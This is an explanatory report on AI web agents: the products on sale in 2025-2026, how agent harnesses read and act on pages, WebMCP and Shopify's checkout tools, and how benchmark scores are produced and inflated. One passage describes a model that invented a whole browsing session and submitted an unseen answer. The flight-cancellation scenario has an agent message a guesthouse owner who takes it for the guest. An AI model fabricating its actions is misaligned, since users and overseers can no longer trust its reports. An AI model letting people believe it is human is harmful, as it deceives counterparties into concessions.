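# AI agents that act on websites for users: reliability, disclosure and oversight

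## What web agents are and whom they deal with

A web agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out on websites. It reads pages, clicks and types, and some agents can also make payments and write to people. The user, the person for whom the agent acts, might ask it to watch for an apartment within a budget, fill in a dentist's form or find a cheaper internet contract. Companies began to offer such agents to the public in 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI included one in its $20-a-month ChatGPT plan, and Meta offered a rival free where it was available, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

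### Agents, chatbots, crawlers and scripts

A chatbot that only answers finishes its work with a piece of text, and a reader who doubts the text can ignore it. An agent's mistakes are harder to ignore. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of AI systems that operate ordinary software, point out that an error which would stay on the page in a conversation can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer of money once the system is working in live software. They write such an agent as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action:

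π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c)

At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t based on the user's goal g, constraints c such as a spending limit, its current observation o_t, and an internal state h_t that keeps track of what it has seen and done so far. Two features of this set-up cause much of the trouble with web agents. First, the agent sees only part of the situation. A fee may appear on the last screen, or a seat may sell while the agent is still comparing prices. Second, the agent acts with the signed-in account's permissions, so a click on "Confirm" takes effect whether or not the agent understood the button.

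The same product often both answers questions and acts for the user. In October 2026 OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension for Google's Chrome browser to look across a user's open tabs. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT only gathers information from those tabs in Chat mode, while in Work mode it can also send messages, fill out forms and download files in them. One of OpenAI's sample instructions tells it to complete a registration form "and stop before submitting", which leaves the last and most consequential click to the user.

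Researchers sort tasks in much the same way. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of agents on the open web, required volunteers to submit "interactive tasks", which involve clicking and working with sites. It told them to leave out "search tasks", which a page of search results or a chatbot could answer.

A crawler is a program that follows links and copies pages in bulk, for a search engine's index or a collection of training text. It has no particular user waiting for a result, and it normally doesn't change the sites it visits. A fixed script can make changes, such as filling in the same order form every Monday, but a programmer has to write each step beforehand, and the script tends to break when the site's designers move a button. An agent works out the steps itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*,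 uses email as an example. A chatbot helps to draft a reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive the message, decide what its user would want to say and send the answer.

### One cancelled flight, and everyone it involves

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's Friday flight to Lisbon. The traveller tells an agent to get them there by Saturday noon, spend no more than 80 euros extra and sort out the hotel room. The agent logs in to the airline's website with the traveller's account. It is now dealing with the website's operator, which designed the pages, wrote the terms of use and may or may not want automated visitors.

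The site offers nothing before Sunday, so the agent opens the support chat. The airline's chatbot replies, and the two AI systems exchange several messages. Then the chatbot hands over to a support worker, who cannot tell from the text whether the passenger is typing. The worker finds a Saturday morning seat for 60 euros more. The agent gets the traveller's approval, pays, and then writes to the owner of a small guesthouse to ask whether they would waive the charge for Friday night. The owner assumes the guest wrote the message and agrees out of sympathy for someone stranded at an airport.

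The airline, its chatbot, its support worker and the guesthouse owner are all counterparties: the people, organisations and software on the other side of the task. The provider is the company that builds the agent and offers it under its own name. None of the counterparties has dealt with the provider, but the provider chose the model, set the rules for when the agent must stop and ask, and perhaps ran the browser on its own machines. The traveller saw one request for approval and read none of the messages.

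Companies advertise agents that can do everything in this story. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's newest agents can make travel arrangements. Meta says its agent, Muse, can "negotiate" for people, and *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) lists selling a car and lowering a bill among its uses. Both require someone else to agree. Even a modest task can take up a stranger's time. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests having the agent contact businesses for quotes through their public forms, and an employee at each business may then have to price the job.

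### From Duplex to the AI browsers

The debate over whether automated agents should disclose what they are began before web agents became products. In May 2018, Google played recordings at its developer conference of a system named Duplex telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant, speaking with pauses and "ums" like a human caller. Critics objected that the people who answered had not been told they were talking to a machine, and Google responded that Duplex would identify itself. A year later, Google announced a version for websites that filled in forms for rental cars and cinema tickets. It shut down the web version in 2022.

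Meanwhile researchers were building practice environments for language models. Anupam and colleagues trace their development. WebShop (2022) was a simulated store with Amazon listings, where an agent could only search and click. Mind2Web (2023) used saved copies of real pages and checked whether the agent chose the same elements as a human had. WebArena (2023) offered working clones of four popular kinds of site and allowed a wider set of actions. WebVoyager (2024) used 15 live websites but excluded any that required a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. None of these environments included a seller or a support worker, so the early research measured whether agents could operate pages and showed little about how they treat people.

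In January 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Operator to paying customers. Operator filled out forms and placed orders in a browser on the company's servers. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out that summer and could also use a user's email and other connected apps, as VentureBeat reported. Other companies built agents into browsers that run on the user's own computer. Perplexity, an AI search company, released one named Comet in July 2025. OpenAI released its own, Atlas, in October, with an Agent Mode that clicked and scrolled through tabs. Orland (2025) tried it on everyday tasks in *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*.

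Automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, which made it little use for longer jobs, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI withdrew Atlas after about ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*) and set 9 August 2026 as its last day (Pulse 2.0, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*). It moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and a Chrome extension.

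### What the products do in late 2026

OpenAI changed its range of agents almost monthly in the second half of 2026. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as working across a user's apps, files and browser. At first, its remote browser could look up flights on public pages but could not sign in or pay, so the Lisbon traveller's agent would have stopped at the airline's login screen. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added a form on 25 August that lets users sign in without showing the model their password.

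OpenAI then launched "dots", always-on agents that take on standing responsibilities instead of single jobs. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's 29 September launch announcement, describes each dot as having its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December), a dot notices that a recently bought television has dropped in price, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. With permission, a dot can fill in saved logins. In the United States, it can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, with the user approving each purchase. By December, an agent on an ordinary subscription could therefore attempt the whole Lisbon job. Keverenge reported that OpenAI also plans to give dots email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into a scheduling thread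 and let it find a time with everyone else.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. It runs on a dedicated remote computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, and people can instruct it through WhatsApp or its own app. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a side panel in Chrome where, it says, Claude can compare open tabs, copy details from a page into a form, or go through a task on a site while the user watches. Anthropic's own always-on agent, Claude Duet, appeared as a research preview on 21 October, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

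Google built its Gemini models into Chrome in 2025 and in January 2026 added auto browse, which clicks through multi-step tasks for paying subscribers in the United States. Perplexity's Comet works in browser tabs on the user's own computer, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's shopping on Amazon. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which it began testing in April 2025, lets customers of its shopping app order from other companies' websites.

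There is no reliable public figure for how many people use these agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that includes everyone who only asks it questions. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Dots come only with paid plans, so that is a rough upper limit on how many people had one, and actual use may be far lower. OpenAI reported in July that more than 5 million people a week used Codex, its agent for programmers, over a million of them for work outside software. Much of that work does not involve websites.

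### Where the agent runs

These products differ in whether the agent uses a browser and, if it does, whose computer the browser runs on.

A local agent, such as ChatGPT's Chrome extension, Claude's side panel or Comet, works in a browser on the user's own machine. ChatGPT's extension can use sites where the user is already signed in, OpenAI tells developers. The visit comes from the user's usual computer, internet connection and account, so the website's operator may have trouble telling the agent from the user. Although the agent runs locally, OpenAI stores the page text it reads and the screenshots it takes as part of the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

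A remote agent works in a browser on the provider's servers. Operator worked this way, and ChatGPT's cloud browser, dots and Muse do now. The task continues after the user shuts the laptop, and the agent has no access to the user's other tabs, cookies or browsing history, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. But once the user has signed in, the open session stays on a computer at OpenAI, Notebookcheck noted. The agent's visits also come from a data centre, so websites can recognise and block them more easily.

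An agent using a direct interface skips the visible page and calls functions that the website's operator has written for software. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes one such interface, WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site offer agents tools for tasks such as searching its documents or updating a shopping cart. The operator decides which tools exist, so it has agreed to deal with agents, at least for those purposes. This category overlaps with local agents, because OpenAI's site tools work inside a browser on the user's computer, within the user's signed-in session, and the agent can go back to clicking where a site has no suitable tool.

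Direct interfaces look tidier than having software press buttons designed for people, but they only work if the other side cooperates. OpenAI's first attempt at one for shopping failed partly because too few merchants did. Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let people buy without leaving the chat. It used a shared standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, that passes payment details as an encrypted token (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. It had been prone to errors, and OpenAI's fee had discouraged most merchants from adopting it (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT Wallet is easier for sellers to support, because they can take the payment through their existing systems, provided that they do not accidentally block the agent and that their fraud checks recognise its purchases as legitimate. Users like browser agents largely because they can start work on almost any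 site without asking its operator first, which is also the reason for most of the operators' complaints.

### Three questions

Evidence from ordinary use is mixed on whether web agents do the job. When MacStories tried the cloud browser's new sign-in feature in August 2026, it failed entirely in Safari on a Mac, but on an iPhone it signed in to two sites and retrieved the data the reviewer wanted.

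The guesthouse owner has a different interest, which is knowing whether they are dealing with a person or an agent. They gave up a night's income for a guest they pictured typing at an airport, and might or might not have done the same for the guest's software. Once dots have their own email addresses, many more people will be in the owner's position, some only because a colleague copied an agent into a thread.

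When Atlas came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that its main defence against hijacking seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" everything it did. A year later, agents do much of their work on a remote computer while the user is asleep or in a meeting. OpenAI has added a view of background activity to the ChatGPT app where users can stop or redirect a dot's tasks (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), but they still have to open it.

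## How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A web agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, shows the model a page. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out in the browser, and the model looks at the result and chooses again. *AutoTailor* (Cao, Szekeres and Faisal, 2026) reports that early web agents commonly followed this pattern, which researchers call ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". The model receives text and images and outputs only text, so whether a click reaches the right button depends partly on the harness.

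### One turn of the loop

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest to look up facts on live websites. At each step, the model receives the task, a description of the actions it may take, a set of rules, a text record of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five most recent screenshots. It replies with a short thought, which compares the page with the goal, and one action. For example, the thought might be that the calendar still shows the wrong month, and the action might be to click the arrow beside it.

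The next stage is grounding, which means finding the right element or screen position for the intended action. If the harness supplies a numbered list of the page's elements, the model can answer with a number. An agent that works from screenshots gives a coordinate instead. The harness then converts the reply into one or more browser commands. Han's "fill" action, for example, places the cursor in a box, clears the box, types the new text and reads the box back to check that the text arrived.

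The harness then waits for the page to settle and reports what happened. Han's harness compares the page's address, title, amount of text and scroll position before and after the action. If nothing has changed, it adds a note for the model that names the element under the click. An early version checked only the main page, not the frames embedded in it, so it reported a successful click inside a frame as having no effect, and the model abandoned an action that had worked. Accurate notes did not always help. On ten tasks where the agent was stuck repeating itself, the model's output acknowledged that nothing had changed, but the agent repeated the action anyway. Han then made the harness limit how often the agent could use certain actions.

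The model also decides when the task is finished. Han's agent does this with a "finished" action that contains the answer, which the rules allow only when the answer is visible on the current screenshot. If the model never takes this action, the harness stops the task after 80 steps or 30 minutes. In one run, the model invented an entire session in a single reply, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer at the first step without having seen the data. Han's harness now keeps only the first action in each reply. For a purchase, the agent should wait for an order number on a confirmation page, because the bank may decline the card after the agent clicks "Pay".

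### What the model sees

The harness can show the model a page as page code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Page code is the text the browser uses to build the page, arranged as a tree of elements called the DOM. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that browsers prepare for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists buttons, links and boxes with their names and states, such as "checkbox, travel insurance, ticked". A screenshot is a picture of the visible part of the page.

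| Form | Cost | Precision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | High on large pages, unless the harness trims it | Exact, because the model names an element | Anything the site draws as a picture; digits that depend on a special font |
| Accessibility tree | Usually the lowest | Exact for elements that the site's developers labelled | Unlabelled icons, layout, pictures |
| Screenshot | Similar for every page, but it adds up when the harness re-sends old images | A few pixels, if the coordinates are converted correctly | Content further down the page, values that appear only under the mouse pointer, some drop-down menus |

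Han measured the cost of screenshots. An average step used about 10,600 input tokens, the units in which providers meter text and images, and only 127 output tokens. The input was large mostly because the harness resent the last five screenshots at every step. A run of 100 tasks cost $170 to $230, or roughly $2 a task.

Page code leaves no doubt about which element the model means, but an agent that relies on it can misread numbers. Some sites put rare characters in the code that only the site's own font displays as digits. Han found that just 3.5% of a line on one such site was disguised this way, but the disguised part was the figure the task asked for. A screenshot shows these digits correctly, but it doesn't show the options in standard drop-down menus, because the browser draws them outside the page. Han's agent clicked one of these menus nine times and gave up.

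Some agents combine the forms. In Set-of-Mark prompting, the harness prints labels over the elements in the screenshot, so the model can use the image and still identify an exact element by its label. Han warns that a combination is not automatically better and plans to test one before adopting it.

### When the choice is right and the click misses

Han's first full run produced an agent that seemed unable to find buttons. The harness was sending screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the service that ran the model shrank them to about 1440 by 810 before passing them to the model. The model gave positions in the smaller image, and the harness applied them unchanged to the full-size page, so every click landed at three quarters of the correct distance from the left and top edges. In an IMDb search form, for example, the "Movie" button was at about (379, 528), but the click landed at about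 (285, 396), above and to the left of the button.

The fault was visible in the logs, where none of the 1,312 clicks had landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. Han fixed it by shrinking the screenshots before sending them to the model and scaling the model's click coordinates back up. The agent had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and its clicks now landed within 1 to 5 pixels of them. A version with this fix and some other changes completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8.

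Han used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all four contest entries, which scored 31, 41, 46 and 57 out of 100. The first entry already included the coordinate fix, so the later gains came from other repairs, such as making clicks work inside embedded frames, and from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Live sites change and each entry ran only once, so some of the rise may be luck. The coordinate problem was also specific to one model and the service that ran it. Even so, testing only the first entry would have underestimated the model.

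### Memory, logins and chat windows

A model can use information from earlier steps only if the harness includes it in the model's input again. Han's harness keeps the whole text record but only five screenshots, so a price the agent saw ten pages ago is lost unless the model wrote it down. Long tasks also fill the record with old clicks, which can make the model overlook a spending limit stated in the first line.

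When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie, a small identifying file, in the browser, which sends it back with every request. A local agent can use the cookies already in the user's browser, so it doesn't need a password. With a remote agent, the user has to sign in once, either by taking over the browser or through a form like OpenAI's. If the session expires halfway through a task, the agent reaches a login page and has to recognise that the user needs to sign in again.

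The harness treats a support chat like any other text box. The agent fills it and presses Enter or clicks "Send", and the message appears under the user's name. Small faults in the harness matter more when a person is reading. According to Han's starting template, a line break at the end of the model's text would press Enter, but the software never pressed it. In a chat, the agent would have treated an unsent message as sent. In about 5% of practice runs, the model also added stray formatting codes to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. In a chat, a support worker would have received them as part of the message.

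The other person can reply at any time, so the agent has to wait and check the page again, and each check uses a step. With a 30-minute limit like Han's, the agent would run out of time in a slow support queue. The model receives the reply as more page text alongside the user's instructions, which is one reason strangers can sometimes hijack an agent.

### Buying two train tickets

Suppose a user asks for two tickets from Vienna to Graz on Friday, leaving after four, with seats together, for at most 90 euros. The agent receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Each numbered step below takes one or more turns of the loop.

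1. The harness opens the railway's website. The agent enters the two stations, picking each from the suggestions that appear as it types, sets the date and the number of passengers, and clicks "Search".
2. The results include a 15:58 train at 29 euros a person and a 16:58 train at 38. The first leaves too early. The agent selects the second and writes "76 euros for two" in its thought, so that the figure stays in the record.
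3. The site asks for a login. The agent pauses while the user takes over the browser and types the password.
4. A seat picker opens. The site draws the carriage as a single picture, so the accessibility tree contains no seats. The model finds two free seats side by side in the screenshot and clicks each by coordinate. A small error could select the wrong seat, so the agent checks the seat numbers in the order summary. The reservation adds 6 euros, and the site holds the seats for 15 minutes.
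5. On the next page the site has already ticked a box for travel insurance, a common dark pattern, and the total stands at 93.80 euros. The user didn't ask for insurance. The agent clears the box and reads the new total, 82 euros.
6. The agent enters the travellers' names and an email address and clicks "Continue". *This cannot be undone.* The user can correct the details later, but the railway has received them.
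7. On the review page the agent checks the date, train, seats and total against the request, then asks the user to approve a payment of 82 euros. If the user refuses, the reservation lapses.
8. The user approves, and the agent clicks "Pay now". *This cannot be undone*, because the fare is non-refundable. If the page freezes, the agent has to look for the order in the user's account before it tries again, since a second click might buy two more tickets.
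9. A confirmation page shows a booking number. The agent passes it on to the user and ends the task.

An agent that compared only the fare at step 2 with the limit would have missed the insurance. It would then have asked the user to approve 93.80 euros, or paid it without asking if its harness required no approval.

### Functions instead of buttons

An agent can avoid much of this work by calling a site's own functions through a direct interface. In *Position*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should rely on such "typed actions", which have defined inputs, structured results and documented behaviour. The railway could offer a search_trains action that takes two stations, a date and the number of passengers, and returns a list of departure times and prices. The agent would not need to find the calendar, and it could still search after a redesign of the page as long as the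 function stayed the same. A log of such calls is also easier to check than a list of coordinates.

Many companies already let outside programs call functions on their servers. Jiang and colleagues observe that these functions often cover searching, while seat selection, baggage and refunds remain on the page and depend on the user's signed-in session. Their proposal covers these steps too. A typed action can run a tested sequence of clicks behind the scenes, so the agent calls one function however the action is carried out.

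Two tasks illustrate the benefit of letting an agent call functions from a program instead of clicking through pages. In one, a traveller to Anchorage wants hotels ranked by their total distance to several museums. With a directions function, the agent wrote a short program that added up the distances from each hotel to the museums. An agent that clicked through Google Maps combined the museums into a single route and used its length instead, so its answer looked plausible but didn't measure what the traveller had asked for. In the other task, a user wants seven kinds of furniture for at most $1,000, with the highest possible ratings. Three candidates of each kind give 2,187 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. The clicking agent picked products one at a time and stopped once their total exceeded the budget, leaving out some kinds of furniture.

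Neither failure came from a missed click. Both agents that succeeded could write and run code on structured data. A clicking agent might have done as well if it had noted the prices and distances it saw and passed them to a similar program. Jiang and colleagues wrote the functions themselves and chose these two examples from their own larger trial, in which agents using the functions completed every one of more than a hundred tasks. The examples show how typed actions help, but not how much of the help comes from the functions alone.

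Cao and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They turned recordings of agents into reusable functions, without help from the website's operator, and tested them on 106 tasks in a practice copy of a discussion forum. An agent that could use 33 of these functions, and click when none fitted, got 90.6% of the tasks right, against 87.5% for clicking alone. Its token cost was 57.8% lower and it took 29.4% less time. An agent limited to the functions got only 60.1% right. The researchers had selected the 33 functions using the same 106 tasks, which probably inflated the results. The savings are still large enough to take seriously, but the gain in correctness is too small.

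Jiang and colleagues argue that even with better models, small errors and forgotten details will accumulate over a long series of clicks, however good each click is. Sites may have little reason to build a second interface, so they suggest that outside developers could write functions for popular sites until the operators take over. That would help where operators are willing. But a company that makes customers click through several offers before they can cancel a subscription doesn't want to replace those pages with a cancel function, and an outsider's version would need repair whenever the company changed the pages.

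### How WebMCP works

WebMCP, the proposed standard behind OpenAI's site tools, lets a web page offer agents typed actions, or tools. As the page loads, its code registers each tool with the browser. The developer must give each tool a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Imperative API*). The agent requests the list of tools from the browser, chooses one by its description, sends the inputs and receives structured data. The list can change from page to page, so the agent has to request it again as it moves through the site.

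For a simple form, the developer can add a few attributes to the existing code instead of writing a new function. In an example from InfoQ (2026), a flight-search form becomes a tool once it has a name and a description. For more complex features, the Chrome developers hope, in their notice *Intent to Experiment*, that most tools will be "thin wrappers around existing code". A railway could probably convert its search form this way with little effort, but its seat picker would need a function that lists the free seats and reserves the chosen ones.

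The standard, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is still an early draft, with editors from Microsoft and Google. The W3C, the main standards body for the web, has not put it on its standards track. Google began a public trial in Chrome in June 2026. According to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, tools work only while the page is open in a browser tab or an embedded browser window. Even an agent that never clicks therefore has to run a browser.

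### Shopify's checkout

The largest known use of WebMCP is in online shopping. In August 2026, Shopify, whose software runs stores for other businesses, added tools to its storefronts that let agents search a store's catalogue, fill the shopper's cart and open the checkout, but not place the order. McSaveney (2026) reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that Shopify removed that limit on 28 September and that store owners did not have to switch anything on.

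Shopify's *Web MCP tools* describes how an agent completes a checkout. One tool reads the current checkout, another changes details such as the address, delivery method or discount code, and a third places the order after the buyer has confirmed it. The tools work in the shopper's own session and accept no login details from the agent. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the agent's update has no effect and the tool returns the current cart.

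Shopify's documentation, quoted by McSaveney, requires the agent to "show the buyer the current order and total, and get their permission" before placing an order. The agent's developer is responsible for this step, and the shop relies on the agent having asked. Other limits are built into the tools. At checkout, the agent cannot change which items are in the order or enter a new card. It can use a card the shopper has saved with Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, or let the shopper choose a payment method. The buyer must complete any identity check the bank requires.

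Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) reports that, in the company's own comparison, an agent using the tools took 10.3 seconds per checkout and cost 58% less than an agent clicking through the page, which took 27.4 seconds. The agent using the tools succeeded in all 60 attempts, and the agent clicking through the page succeeded in 56 of 60. The difference in speed is convincing, at least for the test shops Shopify used. The difference in reliability is less convincing, because if both methods were equally likely to fail, all four failures would still fall on the clicking side about one time in 17.

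### What is left for clicking

Even Shopify's tools don't cover every purchase. McSaveney notes that they are missing from checkouts for business customers and checkouts embedded in other apps, and that add-ons requiring something from the buyer still interrupt the agent. Shopify tells developers to hand the page to the buyer when the checkout offers no tools, and not to bypass a tool by having the agent operate the page's controls. When a site has no suitable tool, OpenAI's agent goes back to clicking, so the two companies' approaches could conflict at a Shopify checkout.

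Most websites offer agents no functions, and others may offer them for only some steps of a task. The Vienna railway could let agents search for trains and reserve seats through WebMCP but leave the pre-ticked insurance box on an ordinary page. The agent would still have to find the box and click to untick it.

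## How often agents succeed, and how that is measured

Researchers test web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for judging the results. They usually report a success rate, the share of attempted tasks that a grader judges fully completed. In late 2026, the best models score above 90% at finding facts on the web and roughly 60 to 65% on a test of long professional tasks. Several of the most careful tests on live websites used older agents, so they are better evidence of how scores can be inaccurate than of what current models can do.

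### Scores of the current models

The newest comparison comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that the predecessor scored 59.3%, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 59%.

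The September results also cover individual skills that a web agent needs. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents could already manage short desktop tasks a few months before. R&D World (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a June score of 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Humans score 72.4% on the same test, according to gentic.news.

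Looking things up, finding the right button and finishing short desktop jobs are therefore largely solved, but longer jobs are not. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they can be higher than the share of tasks completed. They also come from a subset of tasks that works without internet access, so they don't measure how well agents do on live websites.

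Comparing agents from different companies is harder still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists computer use among the areas where the model improved most. But according to OpenAI, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading when it tested the model on OSWorld 2.0, so the result is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI's table includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but gives no browsing or computer-use score for it.

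A high rank does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. The research organisation Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch was not testing web browsing in particular, but someone choosing a web agent from a ranking should expect a similar gap between rank and performance.

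### What goes into a score

Benchmark designers decide which tasks to include, whether to use live websites or copies, who grades the results and how many attempts each agent gets.

Copies of websites make grading easier. The tester can reset a copied shop after every run, show each agent the same products, and check the shop's database to see whether the order went through. REAL (2025) used copies of 11 well-known sites, and the best model that spring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the 112 tasks. But copies tend to be simpler than the originals. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often lack the elaborate date pickers, pop-ups and embedded frames of real sites. Live sites have these features, but they change from one test to the next, and an outside tester cannot check their databases.

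On a live site, a person or another AI model has to judge the outcome from the agent's answer and screenshots. Using a model is cheaper but less dependable. Akkil and colleagues cite results in which automatic graders disagreed with human graders on 20 to 40% of tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark. With errors that large, a lead of two or three percentage points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

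Scores also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, so a user on a lower setting may get worse results. The harness also affects scores. In the June figures from R&D World, Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, got 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

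Scores on the same leaderboard may not cover the same tasks. Newsroom America reports that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. The exclusion could affect the result a good deal or hardly at all, depending on how many tasks the test has and how the fallback model did on those nine.

### Online-Mind2Web and the drop from 89%

At the end of 2024, the developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, reported that it completed 89% of the WebVoyager tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley suspected that agents were less capable than such scores suggested. In 2025 they built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, to approximate how people would really use an agent.

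Browser Use completed about 30% of the new tasks. Several other recent agents did about as badly, and were no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Operator was the exception, completing 61%.

The drop from 89% to 30% is too large to be explained by an unlucky run, but the two scores come from different tasks on different sites. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the old score was inflated or the new test is harder. The new results do undermine the claim of rapid progress, because SeeAct and its successors scored about the same on the same test. Testing what was wrong with the old scores required going back to WebVoyager itself.

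### What an audit of WebVoyager found

For a 2026 study by Akkil and colleagues, two people independently read all 643 WebVoyager tasks. The researchers then looked at how different developers had used them. Some tasks were unclear. One told the agent to "book" a hotel in Paris when its writer only wanted the agent to find one. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed. Developers replaced these with later dates of their own choosing, and a date further in the future can require more clicks through a calendar.

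About 15% of the tasks hardly needed a web agent. For example, a model can probably name the world record for the men's 100 metres from memory. Agents could also leave a difficult site and look for the answer with a search engine. Finding a recipe this way, for instance, helps the user but doesn't test whether the agent can operate the recipe site.

Developers then ran the tasks under different rules:

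| Agent | Reported success rate | Tasks left out | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87% | Some, number unknown | Unknown |
| Browser Use | 89% | 55 | Software, then people for the tasks not marked as successes |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 8 | Software |
| Project Mariner (Google) | 83.5%, or 90.5% when it searched through several possible paths | Some, number unknown | Three people per task, by majority vote |
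| Agent-E | 73.2% | None | One person |

Browser Use's developers left out 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, such as by accepting a chocolate chip cookie recipe with 4.5 stars when the original task required five. Agent-E's developers kept every task and counted it as a failure when a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. Agent-E has the lowest score in the table, but these scores don't show whether it was the worst agent.

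Browser Use's grading method inflates scores even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, and the grading software misjudges one in five successes and one in five failures. It marks 14 successes as failures and 6 failures as successes. People recheck the apparent failures and correct those 14, but nobody rechecks the apparent successes, so the published score is 76%. Rechecking a random sample of the apparent successes would have revealed the problem.

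### Operator's second result

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks. Each task names the site the agent must use, and a script sets any dates a fixed number of days ahead. A person may help the agent past a CAPTCHA. The agent can retry a task if the site goes down, but not if the agent makes a mistake or crashes. Two researchers grade every task against written criteria, and in the published test they agreed 95.9% of the time.

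Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, 18 percentage points below the 87% OpenAI had reported. With 535 tasks, the margin of error is about four points either way.

Harder tasks explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If Operator completed all of the easy 15% of tasks in OpenAI's test, its total of 87% implies that it completed about 85% of the rest. About 10% of the tasks in the new version need deeper reasoning, more navigation or fast-changing information. If Operator had failed all of those and still completed 85% of the others, it would have scored about 76%. The remaining difference may come from stricter grading, keeping the agent on one site, or changes to the sites. Outsiders cannot break it down further because they don't know which tasks OpenAI left out or who graded the rest.

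The auditors also have an interest in the result, since most of them work for Emergence AI, the company behind Agent-E. They ran only Operator on the new benchmark, but they have published the tasks and their grading tool, so others can repeat the test. The Operator results no longer show how well current products perform, because OpenAI has replaced Operator more than once.

Operator's success rate averaged 68.6% but varied widely between sites. It completed every task on Apple's website and only 35% on Booking.com. These figures are rough because each site had only about 35 tasks. Operator's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 50% on Booking.com, and it was almost certainly above 90% on Apple's site. Either the reported 87% or the corrected 68.6% would have badly misled someone who mostly wanted help with hotels.

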